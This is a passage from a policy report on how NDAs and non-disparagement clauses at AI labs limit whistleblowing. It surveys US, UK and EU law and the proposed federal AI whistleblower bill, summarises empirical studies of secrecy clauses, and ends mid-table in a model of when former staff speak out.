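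The SEC doesn't have to show that a clause silenced anyone. In its first such case, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the form had stopped. In 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it had required about 400 departing employees who wanted their deferred pay to declare that they had filed no complaints with any government agency. JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with its clients.

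The rule also applies to private companies, which most AI labs were when they wrote these contracts. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. Whistleblowers made a similar allegation against OpenAI in 2024.

The engineer might also fear a lawsuit over trade secrets, since her report could describe how the thief got the model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity from trade-secret claims if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out can still sue an employee for misusing a trade secret, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under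 the Act.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe a federal criminal provision that protects people who give a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Anyone who retaliates against them for doing so can face up to ten years in prison. The provision would not protect someone who took the same information to Congress.

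California's Labor Code covers reports of more than securities fraud. An employer may not adopt or enforce a policy that stops staff from telling a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe breaks a state or federal law, even if they turn out to be wrong.

In the UK, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, but leaves the rest of the agreement in force. According to IBTimes UK, protected disclosures can concern subjects including criminal offences, legal breaches and dangers to health and safety, provided the worker reasonably believes that disclosure is in the public interest. The clause at Google DeepMind is therefore void where it would block such a report, but section 43J doesn't void its ban on ordinary criticism.

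The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, also prevents people from waiving its protections by contract. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as financial services, product safety and data protection. Some countries have extended their versions to other crimes.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Much of what worries people inside AI labs breaks no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for the people who signed the June 2024 open letter, because those laws protect reports of violations and the risks the signers feared "weren't illegal yet".

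The federal trade-secret immunity also covers only reports of a suspected violation of law, so it would not protect the engineer if the lab may lawfully release a model that helps people make weapons. The SEC rule could help her if the lab had told investors that the model was safe, since she might then be reporting that it had misled them. But she would have to present a warning about public safety as a complaint about investor protection, to an agency with no expertise in biological weapons.

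#### California's frontier AI law

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, whose whistleblower provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. A few months before the governor signed it, Bommasani and colleagues advised the state that clear whistleblower protections could bring out information beyond what developers choose to disclose.

Under SB 53, the developer of a frontier model may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting a violation of SB 53, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. The same ban covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include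 help with a biological weapon, so the engineer's warning could qualify even if the release itself was lawful.

An employee could take a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

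SB 53's main limit is its definition of a covered employee, who must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs biology tests probably qualifies, but a colleague who builds the training software and happens to see the results may not. On its face, the definition would also exclude a contractor, an outside evaluator or a communications officer asked to describe the tests more favourably than they deserve. Some of the best evidence about how a lab makes decisions comes from people outside its safety teams, and the law gives them little protection unless they can point to a suspected violation.

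The protection may also be temporary. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a package in the US House of Representatives that would override state laws on how developers build AI models for a renewable three-year period. According to the office of Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Her co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a floor vote in December 2026. It is unclear what would happen to SB 53's whistleblower provisions. If Congress overrode them without replacing them, a contract could again forbid warnings about dangers that break no law.

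#### British and European rules

Under British law, a worker can make a protected disclosure if she reasonably believes that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered, whether or not the danger is illegal. In a 2004 case about breaches of legal duties, an employment appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. An engineer who believes a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster might therefore fail the test if a tribunal asked whether the disaster was likely. Her better argument would be that releasing the model was likely to endanger people, which is closer to the wording of the Act. Tribunals have rarely had to apply that wording to risks of this sort.

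She would also have to find the right regulator. The government keeps a list of bodies that can receive protected disclosures, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner. Each covers its own subject, and none has a general remit over advanced AI.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches, including acts that look lawful but defeat the purpose of the rules. It does not cover a safety warning that involves no breach. The AI Act leaves fewer warnings in that category, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and keep their models secure. A lab that noticed a weapons risk and did nothing may have broken those duties. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered reports of AI Act infringements, so an engineer in the EU no longer has to connect her concern to an older field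 such as product safety.

The directive also protects more people than SB 53 does. Former workers, shareholders, self-employed contractors and subcontractors' staff can rely on it if they learned of the breach through work. But an employee in San Francisco might struggle to use it against her employer, even if the model is sold in Europe, because the protection depends on the national laws of member states.

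### Taking the same danger to a newspaper

The answers change most when the engineer calls a journalist. SB 53 does not include the press among the people who may receive her warning, and no general federal law would stop the lab from enforcing its NDA. Gitau and colleagues say that legal protection for employees who go directly to the public is unprecedented in the United States.

California comes closest to an exception, but only for illegal conduct. Since 2022, its law has prohibited employers from using separation agreements, or non-disparagement agreements required for employment, to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The law doesn't limit whom they may tell. An agreement that bans criticism must include a sentence preserving the right to disclose such acts, and a departing employee must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's old seven-day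 deadline would normally have met the five-day requirement.

The law counts any conduct that an employee reasonably believes is unlawful as an unlawful act. SB 53 makes it illegal for a lab to break its published safety framework, so such a failure might count. But legislators wrote the secrecy law mainly with harassment and discrimination in mind and placed it in a statute about those subjects, so a court could read the law's phrase "in the workplace" more narrowly. The secrecy law also lets employers protect trade secrets and confidential information that do not involve unlawful acts, so it doesn't help an employee who wants to disclose a danger that breaks no law.

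In the UK, the engineer could speak to a newspaper if she reasonably believed her information was substantially true, was not acting for personal gain and behaved reasonably in the circumstances. She would normally also have to meet a further condition, such as having already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or reasonably expecting retaliation. This further condition does not apply if the failure is exceptionally serious. A tribunal would consider whom she told, so a guarded interview about a weak safety test is easier to defend than publishing the test results, which might help someone build the weapon.

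The EU sets comparable conditions for going public about a breach. The engineer can usually do so if she has reported it to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively.

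These conditions make sense for information that could do harm if it spread. But it is hard for an engineer to know before she acts whether she meets them, because a judge will decide months later whether her belief was reasonable, and she might be out of work in the meantime.

The American approach relies on officials to act on what they hear. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal discusses Christopher Wylie, a former worker at the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica who went public instead. He risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements when he revealed that the firm had harvested tens of millions of Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed. The case is a reason to doubt that regulators will always learn of a problem before the public does, though it doesn't prove that a confidential report would have failed.

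### Criticising the people in charge

The law protects the post about the careless chief executive least of all the disclosures, even though it reveals no secret. British and EU whistleblower law covers information about specified wrongdoing, and an opinion of someone's character usually contains none. The engineer would have a stronger claim to protection for writing "he cancelled the biology tests on 4 March", but that statement would raise a problem under the NDA.

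American labour law offers some protection against non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, unionised or not, the right to act together over their working conditions. In McLaren Macomb, decided in February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board considered severance agreements that a Michigan hospital had offered to 11 workers when it dismissed them. The agreements banned the workers from disparaging the hospital or revealing the agreements' terms. The Board ruled that offering the agreements was itself illegal, because their broad wording could discourage workers from discussing their conditions or helping colleagues.

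The decision doesn't protect everyone at an AI lab, because the Act excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors. A researcher who supervises no one could rely on it, but Jan Leike, who co-led a team, probably couldn't. People who were present when a lab decided on a launch are more likely than other staff to be excluded.

Whether the law protects criticism also depends on its subject. In 1953, the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their dispute with management over working terms. A post about a lab overworking its safety testers concerns working conditions, but a post about the dangers of the lab's models looks more like the leaflets, unless the author can connect those dangers to her own work.

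McLaren Macomb also has less legal support than it did in 2023. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 but declined to endorse the Board's broader change to the rules. In February 2025, the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had told its lawyers to apply the decision widely. Neither step overturned the decision, but the Board can, and it often reverses earlier rulings when its majority changes. An employee who wants to rely on the decision would need to check whether it is still in force.

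Under a separate California law, employers may not stop staff from disclosing information about their working conditions. This helps protect complaints about hours or retaliation, but does little to protect general criticism of a chief executive's judgement.

### The proposed federal whistleblower law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill the gap in federal law. It would let the engineer report the weapon risk to a regulator even if the release was legal.

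US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would bar employers from dismissing, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing current or former employees or independent contractors for reporting two kinds of problem. The first is a security weakness that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. The second is an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would cover reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a person at the company with authority to act.

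The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring of model tests. Had the bill been law, it would have protected them if they had repeated the warning to a senator and reasonably believed the danger was specific and substantial, but not if they had told The New York Times.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue and have a jury hear the case. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

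Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights a six-year period for claims, but that period applies to lawsuits. Complaints to the department would follow the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days. Someone who waited a year, believing she had six, could miss the deadline for the department complaint, which comes first.

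#### Support for the bill

Grassley supports the AI whistleblower bill largely because NDAs inhibit people who know something is wrong from "coming to Congress to talk about it" (Whistleblower Network News, *Senator AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability*). He also argued that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with a fast-moving industry (Senator Coons's office, 2025). This is persuasive because legislators can't request documents they don't know exist.

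Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would have to prove only that they had acted in good faith, not that anyone had broken the law. This is another advantage of the act, because an engineer rarely has access to enough of a company's records to prove a violation before she reports it.

Supporters also want to strengthen the bill. Gitau and colleagues object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they believe has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Under that wording, an employee would have to show that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, while the company could defend almost any response as appropriate. They want the bill to protect reports of the danger itself.

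They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Under the current text, an employee who reported that a lab had ignored its safety framework under SB 53 might have no federal claim, because SB 53 is a California law. The bill may also leave out outside evaluators, who work for their own organisations, often under unpaid partnerships with a lab, and so may not count as the lab's employees or contractors. California agreed in September 2026 to certify independent AI evaluators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but certification would not bring them within the federal bill.

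Narrow definitions have weakened whistleblower laws before. In 2002, Congress protected employees who reported fraud at listed companies, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Gitau and colleagues report that many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later had to amend the law.

Courts have also not settled whether back pay includes shares that had not yet vested. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 in salary and $1.5 million in stock a year, and spends one year out of work. Double back pay on the salary alone would give her $400,000, much less than the stock she lost. If back pay included the stock, she would receive $3.4 million. Under the current text, she might recover some of the stock's value as ordinary damages, but that would depend on the judge.

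Proving the motive for a dismissal is also hard. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The bill would require a claimant to show only that her report contributed to the decision. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if the company acted against her within 90 days of the report, unless the company proved otherwise. California already has such a presumption for some claims.

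#### Objections to the bill

The bill covers far more than AI labs. Its definition of an employer includes almost any business that pays someone, and its definition of an "AI violation" includes any federal offence related to the use of AI. It might protect a warehouse worker who reported that scheduling software was cheating staff of overtime. Employers could reasonably complain that a law justified by catastrophic risks would expose them to lawsuits over routine disputes that other statutes already cover. Supporters can answer that the bill costs nothing to a company that doesn't retaliate.

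Security is a more serious concern. Unlike the trade-secret immunity, the bill does not require that disclosures to a member of Congress be made in confidence. A well-meaning employee could give a congressional office the design of a model, or a test showing how it helps with a weapon, and the office might have no secure way to store it. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so some other secrecy laws may still apply, but it gives employees little guidance on how much material they may take. Requiring secure channels for the most sensitive material would answer most of this objection without restoring the lab's power to silence employees.

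The bill would prevent a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who had made a protected report, but it would not prohibit the company from asking people to sign a misleading one. Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban modelled on the SEC rule, because an employee who believes a void clause is valid may never report anything.

#### Where the bill stands

The bill has three Republican and four Democratic sponsors in the Senate, according to BillTrack50. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the committee responsible for it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, which may or may not have included his. Legal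 500 described Grassley's bill as still pending on 5 November.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Several of the bill's sponsors will be in the majority, which should help, but the new leaders have not decided how to handle AI legislation.

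### What a lab can still keep out of public view

For now, a lab in California can lawfully use an NDA to stop staff from telling the public about most of its lawful decisions. For example, the NDA can stop them from disclosing who overruled a safety team, which optional tests the company skipped, how confident its researchers were in the results, or why a release date moved. The lab can also forbid its managers to say whether they trust the chief executive. An outside evaluator under contract may have even less protection than an employee.

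A former employee who discloses favourable evidence, such as how a safety committee delayed a launch, also has no whistleblower protection if nobody broke a law, because she is reporting neither wrongdoing nor an unaddressed danger.

The law therefore protects accusations against a lab more than ordinary descriptions of how it works. Even the accusations may not reach the public, since American law mostly protects people who take them to officials, who often keep them confidential. A lab can't lawfully use a contract to prevent someone from reporting fraud. But when nobody speaks publicly about a contested launch, outsiders can't tell from public silence alone whether the decision was careful, reckless but legal, or the subject of a complaint that an agency is already investigating.

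## Measured effects of secrecy clauses on what workers say

Whether a court would enforce a secrecy clause doesn't determine its effect on what workers say, because some workers may obey a clause that a court would void and others may never have meant to speak. To measure the effect, researchers need workers whose clauses change while little else does. Laws limiting secrecy clauses in California, New Jersey and Illinois, which took effect in 2019 and 2020, came close to creating these conditions. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) uses these laws to study what workers wrote about their employers on Glassdoor, a website where current and former staff post anonymous reviews.

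### Three state laws and millions of employer reviews

California's law, in force since January 2019, stopped employers from making staff sign away the right to disclose unlawful acts at work. It expressly named non-disparagement agreements and applied to contracts already signed. New Jersey's law covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment, and Illinois's law applied only to new contracts. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier version of the study, described the method in detail. The researchers' data could not separate NDAs from non-disparagement clauses, so they used "broad NDA" for any contract that stops workers from sharing information generally.

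The three states adopted other workplace laws at about the same time, including rules on harassment training, and raised their minimum wages. A simple before-and-after comparison would not have separated the effects of these changes, so the researchers compared industries. In a survey of 33,000 workers, 41% of those in construction reported having an NDA, against 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If the new laws freed people to criticise their employers, ratings should have fallen most in industries where more workers had signed NDAs.

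Suppose, with invented figures, that ratings of professional services firms in California fall by 0.05 stars after the law, while ratings of construction firms there rise by 0.05. The gap between the two changes by 0.10 stars. If the same gap changes by 0.02 in states without such a law, the remaining 0.08 is the estimated effect of the law. Economists call this a triple difference because it compares periods, industries and states at once.

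The 2022 estimate implies an effect of about 0.08 stars for those two industries, against an average rating of 3.5. The headline figure is larger, a fall of about 5%, or 0.16 stars, because the researchers scaled their estimate to compare an industry where 60% of workers have NDAs with one where nobody does. No industry in their data had a share below 41%, so the headline figure depends on assuming that the effect grows linearly with the share of workers who have NDAs, starting from zero.

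*How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from Sojourner's employer, the Upjohn Institute, gives the final figures, which are close to the earlier ones.

| What changed after the laws | 2022 working paper | 2026 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Average employer rating | Down 5% | Down 6% |
| Mentions of harassment | Up 22% | Up 24% |
| Length of the "Cons" section | Up 8% | Up 8% |
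| Length of the "Pros" section | No clear change | No change |
| Advice to management | Up 3% | Up 6% |

The unchanged "Pros" section is the most telling result. If people had simply become more talkative, they would have written more praise as well. The harassment increase sounds large because it is measured against a low base. In the working paper, about 19 reviews in 1,000 mentioned harassment or bullying, and the laws added roughly four more per 1,000.

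Workers also became more willing to identify themselves. Reviewers can leave out their job title, and in the working paper 16% of those who gave one to three stars did so. The laws cut that share by almost a quarter. Harsher reviews would normally come with more concealment, since *What's the Inside Scoop* (Sockin and Sojourner, 2020) found that people who post negative information are more likely to hide who they are. Because reviews instead became both harsher and more open, the results suggest that workers had been hiding from retaliation. However, Glassdoor changed its form in December 2018, just before California's law began, and some users lost the option to hide their titles. The researchers saw a similar drop in other states and allowed for it, but the timing makes this finding less secure than the one on ratings.

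Some of the change came from people who had been posting all along. Among workers who reviewed more than one employer, the same person's ratings fell by about 11% after the laws. Repeat reviewers are a small and perhaps unusual group, but before the laws they seem to have softened their criticism rather than withheld it. A former lab employee who speaks publicly while under a non-disparagement clause may do the same, so a mild statement is weak evidence that the person's opinion is mild.

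### Other explanations for the fall in ratings

The researchers could not see when any misconduct took place, so they could not rule out that workplaces got worse after the laws. They think this is unlikely, partly because reviewers can describe events from years earlier, and partly because an employer that can no longer hide misconduct has less reason to tolerate it.

Publicity is a more serious rival explanation. The #MeToo movement had encouraged people to speak about harassment well before the laws took effect. Ratings in the three states dipped briefly within three months of the first reports about film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017. News coverage of NDAs peaked in the year before each law. When the researchers adjusted for that coverage, the fall in ratings shrank by a fifth and the fall in hidden job titles by about a quarter. So some workers probably spoke up because they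 had read about NDAs rather than because their own contract had changed.

Ratings also fell in categories such as career opportunities and senior management, even though the laws protected only disclosures about unlawful conduct. Workers may have believed the laws covered more than they did, or may have misjudged what their NDAs prohibited.

The result could be due to chance, because the data include millions of reviews but only three states that changed their laws. Sockin and colleagues tested this by assigning the laws to three states at random 500 times, and 5% of these trials produced a larger fall in ratings than the real one. That is at the edge of what statisticians conventionally accept. New Jersey on its own showed no clear effect, which fits its narrower law but means the finding depends on California and Illinois. In addition, 41% of reviews gave no location. When the researchers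 guessed the missing states from each employer's other reviews, the effect shrank, but ratings still fell.

The versions also differ on which employers were most affected. According to the Upjohn Institute, the fall in ratings was concentrated among firms that already had low ratings, whereas the working paper had found more negative reviews for firms with above-average ratings. This difference matters to job seekers comparing employers, but it doesn't change the main conclusion that secrecy clauses had been suppressing criticism, though the size of that effect is less certain than its direction.

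### Complaints to regulators and stories in the press

Bad reviews are low-stakes, so they are a poor guide to whether people will report something serious. Sockin and colleagues therefore also counted complaints to federal agencies. Charges of sexual harassment rose by 26% after the laws, though the increase was clear only among men, because women's charges had started rising a year earlier. Safety inspections that followed complaints rose by 43%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance, and the pandemic was giving people new things to complain about at the time.

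Cheng, Li and Yang found in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* that whistleblowers prompted significantly more safety inspections at facilities in states that had restricted NDAs. American workers could generally report safety hazards to the government even before these laws, so some had probably held back reports that no contract could legally prevent.

Insiders' accounts of AI labs often reach the public through journalists, so the effect of NDAs on news coverage is especially relevant. In *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found that the press published more news about companies after states restricted NDAs, and that the news was more negative. They acknowledge that journalists may also have looked harder for information, since the bills themselves attracted coverage. This makes the effect of a clause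 harder to estimate. Coverage of a lab may likewise grow because its staff feel freer to speak, or because a scandal has led more reporters to call them.

### Clauses that no court would enforce

Several US states don't enforce noncompetes (promises not to join or start a rival company), but employers there still ask people to sign them. Researchers can therefore study how an unenforceable contract affects the people who sign it.

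Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) surveyed about 11,500 American workers for *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*. Workers with noncompetes were less likely to change jobs, and those who did were more likely to avoid competitors, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. Workers with noncompetes searched for jobs and received offers at about the same rate as other workers, but often gave the noncompete as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer.

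*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), an earlier draft based on the same survey, reports that noncompetes played a part in about 40% of decisions to reject a competitor's offer. People who expected their employer to sue and a court to side with it were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to reject an offer because of their noncompete. How strictly the state enforced noncompetes made no difference to whether people saw theirs as a barrier.

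A reminder from the employer was associated with a 39-point increase, and beliefs about lawsuits mattered much less once the researchers controlled for reminders. But employers do not send reminders at random. They may send them to the workers they think are most likely to join a rival, or whom they are most willing to sue, so the reminder itself probably accounts for only part of the difference.

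In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to think noncompetes, including their own, are binding even when they are clearly unenforceable. In an experiment, the researchers then told workers whether their noncompete was enforceable. This changed what workers believed and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable clause was still a factor in their decisions about taking a new job.

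Unlike a survey, an experiment can show whether people who sign differ from people who don't. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, and randomly varied whether the contract contained a noncompete. Removing the noncompete raised movement between the two competing employers by 36% to 52%. Many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm wrote to them after they had left. Some Google DeepMind staff also seemed unaware of their clauses.

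All the contracts in the experiment included an NDA, and Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that removing the noncompete led to leaks of secrets. This gives some support to the idea that an NDA alone can protect a company's information, though a freelance recruiter has far less valuable confidential information than someone who trains AI models.

These studies concern where people work rather than what they say. Speaking out is probably easier to deter than changing jobs, because workers who ignore a noncompete get a better job but usually gain nothing by ignoring a non-disparagement clause. A slight worry about being sued may therefore be enough to keep them quiet.

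The findings are also relevant to the assurances labs have given. When Google told staff that it would not enforce its clause against people who leave, it gave them information somewhat like what Prescott and Starr gave their subjects. An employer's promise may reassure people more than a statement of the law, since the employer is the one who would sue. But the promise leaves the old contracts in place, so it probably makes only some people more willing to speak.

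Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) found in *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* that only 10% of workers negotiate over their noncompetes. If non-disparagement clauses are similar, most people bound by them signed the company's standard wording.

### What moves people to report

Contracts are only one reason workers stay quiet. In *Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2021) found that workers report less harassment when they have worse jobs or less income to fall back on if dismissed, because they are more afraid of retaliation. A bad job market can therefore keep a company's workers quiet even if their contracts don't change.

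Some people report despite the danger. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, chosen at random from public lists of well-known cases. None of the cases came from an AI lab, although the researchers wanted to learn how a government office for AI whistleblowers should work.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27% of cases, which is notable because rewards were rarely available. Fear of retaliation had held back more than 40%, with good reason, since their employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases and speaking out harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. (The ranges reflect cases in which the facts were unclear.)

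Half of them first took their concerns to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. If staff at AI labs behave similarly, many public complaints will come from people who tried internal channels first and were unhappy with the response. Concerns that a manager resolved may never become public, so a reader who sees only the public complaints would underestimate how often internal channels work.

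Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by consulting several accounts of each case and considering what colleagues who stayed silent stood to lose. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they could claim a share of any money the government recovered.

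The larger problem is that the lists contain famous people whose reports succeeded, so the review offers little evidence about those who tried and failed, and even less about those who never tried. Only 13% of the 30 reported anonymously, but the researchers attribute this to the sample, since a named whistleblower makes a better news story. The figure for moral motives could also be too high, because people with strong convictions are the most likely to speak when they have a lot to lose by speaking. A similar selection effect is suspected in the public record on AI labs.

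### How widespread NDAs change the meaning of silence

When only a few companies silence their staff, a job seeker who finds no complaints about an employer can be somewhat reassured. As NDAs spread, good and bad employers begin to look alike. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* that the absence of negative information becomes "increasingly uninformative about workplace quality". They cite an estimate that 57% of American employees definitely or probably had an NDA in 2017, and that 88% of firms used one with at least some staff.

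By the same argument, if job seekers give an employer no credit for an absence of complaints, it gains less from treating staff well and may spend less on doing so. One company cannot easily fix this by dropping its own NDAs, because criticism of it would become public while criticism of its rivals stayed hidden, and it would have no reliable way to prove that it is better. A law that stops every employer from using these NDAs would solve the problem.

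deHaan and colleagues studied 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020. They compared sites of the same company inside and outside those states, which rules out explanations that apply to the company as a whole. After the laws, sites in the affected states filled vacancies faster, and their working conditions improved on measures including injuries and safety violations. The result on vacancies held when they compared only sites in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border.

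The paper is an early draft, and it tests the theory's consequences rather than whether secrecy clauses keep workers silent. It relies on Sockin and colleagues, among others, for evidence that the laws led to more negative information coming out. Many of the 13 states' laws dealt mainly with sexual harassment and may have improved workplaces directly by making managers more careful. Faster hiring is consistent with job seekers being better able to judge employers, but it would also follow if the jobs had become more attractive.

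The paper also considers what a careful reader might infer from silence. NDAs rarely stop people from praising an employer, so a company that draws no complaints and little praise may have something to hide. This inference is weaker for AI labs, where confidentiality rules can also keep staff from giving specific praise.

### How far the findings carry over to AI labs

None of these studies covers an AI lab. The closest in setting is *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, in which Chen, Ma and Zhang followed more than 50,000 American start-ups with venture capital funding, though they measured hiring rather than what workers said. After states weakened NDAs in harassment cases, the start-ups hired about 8% fewer women, with the drop mainly among junior women. This suggests that employers can respond to such laws in ways that hurt the people the laws were meant to help.

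There is good reason to expect secrecy clauses to silence people more effectively at AI labs than at ordinary employers. Sockin and colleagues expected Glassdoor's anonymity to weaken the effect they were measuring, because an unnamed reviewer at a large firm is hard to identify. Someone who describes an argument over a model's release is much easier to identify if only six people attended the meeting. The researchers' estimates suggested larger effects at smaller firms, but the difference was too slight to distinguish from chance.

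Lab employees also have far more money at stake than Glassdoor reviewers, who might fear a lawyer's letter or the loss of a job. Employees leaving OpenAI in early 2024 faced a written threat to equity they had already earned, which in Daniel Kokotajlo's case was worth about $2 million. An NDA alone does not set the labs apart. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) reports that 73% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs have one.

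Other differences suggest the effect may be smaller for AI researchers. They can usually find another well-paid job, so by Dahl and Knepper's reasoning they should be harder to intimidate than most workers. But a new salary doesn't replace forfeited equity, and someone who specialises in AI safety may have only a handful of possible employers, all of whom might be wary of a public critic. Many of these researchers also believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, which gives them a stronger moral reason to speak than a reviewer complaining about working hours. Since 2024, OpenAI has released most signers from their promise not to criticise it, so the effect there is probably smaller than it was.

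The American studies are most useful for predicting changes in general criticism, such as a claim that managers treat safety testing as a formality. A Glassdoor review can be scathing without disclosing anything secret. The laws freed people to talk about unlawful conduct but still protected trade secrets, and much of what outsiders want to know about AI labs is confidential and lawful.

For the same reason, the 6% fall in ratings is not a reliable estimate for the labs. It is an average across millions of reviews, most of which concern everyday matters like pay and management. It doesn't measure what share of former lab staff would criticise their employer if they were free to, and that share could be much higher or close to zero. The studies support the more modest expectation that clauses hold back criticism more than praise and that some people who do speak tone down what they say.

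OpenAI's release of former staff from non-disparagement agreements in May 2024 offers a possible test of whether those agreements suppressed criticism. A researcher could count how often released signers criticised the company before and after the release, and compare them with people who had left without signing anything. The comparison would be rough because Vox's reports had appeared days earlier and might have prompted both groups to speak, the NDAs stayed in force, and a few prominent critics could dominate such a small sample. The researcher would also need to know who had signed which version and when OpenAI released them, and probably only OpenAI has complete records of that.

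## A numerical model of which former employees speak

Even without the labs' records, outsiders can work out what to expect if former employees weigh the value of speaking against what they could lose by it. They can then use invented numbers to see how large the distortion in the public evidence could be.

### The speaking rule

Suppose a former employee criticises her old lab in public only if

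V > p × L + R

V is the value a former employee places on speaking, measured as the most she would pay for the chance. She believes the lab will enforce its clause with probability p. L is what she would lose if it did, including equity and damages. R is the harm to her career and personal life from speaking, such as a lost reference, strained friendships or a wary future employer. Sockin and colleagues start from a similar idea, that the legal risk of breaching an NDA makes workers less willing to share negative information.

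Whether she speaks depends more on her own estimate of p than on a lawyer's. Prescott and Starr found that wrongly believing a noncompete is enforceable probably also makes workers think their employer is more likely to sue.

L can be larger than the equity. OpenAI's old exit papers made a signer who broke her promises liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that this liability had no upper limit. A 1% chance of owing $20 million adds $200,000 to the right-hand side of the rule, the same as a 10% chance of losing $2 million.

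The table applies the rule to five invented people who all have concerns about their old lab. With a clause, p × L is $200,000 for each of them.

| Person | V | R | Without a clause | With a clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left amicably and hopes to work with old colleagues again | $150,000 | $100,000 | Speaks | Silent |
| Left amicably and is looking for a job in a small field | $150,000 | $250,000 | Silent | Silent |
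| Believes the lab's next model could cause a catastrophe | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | Speaks | Speaks |
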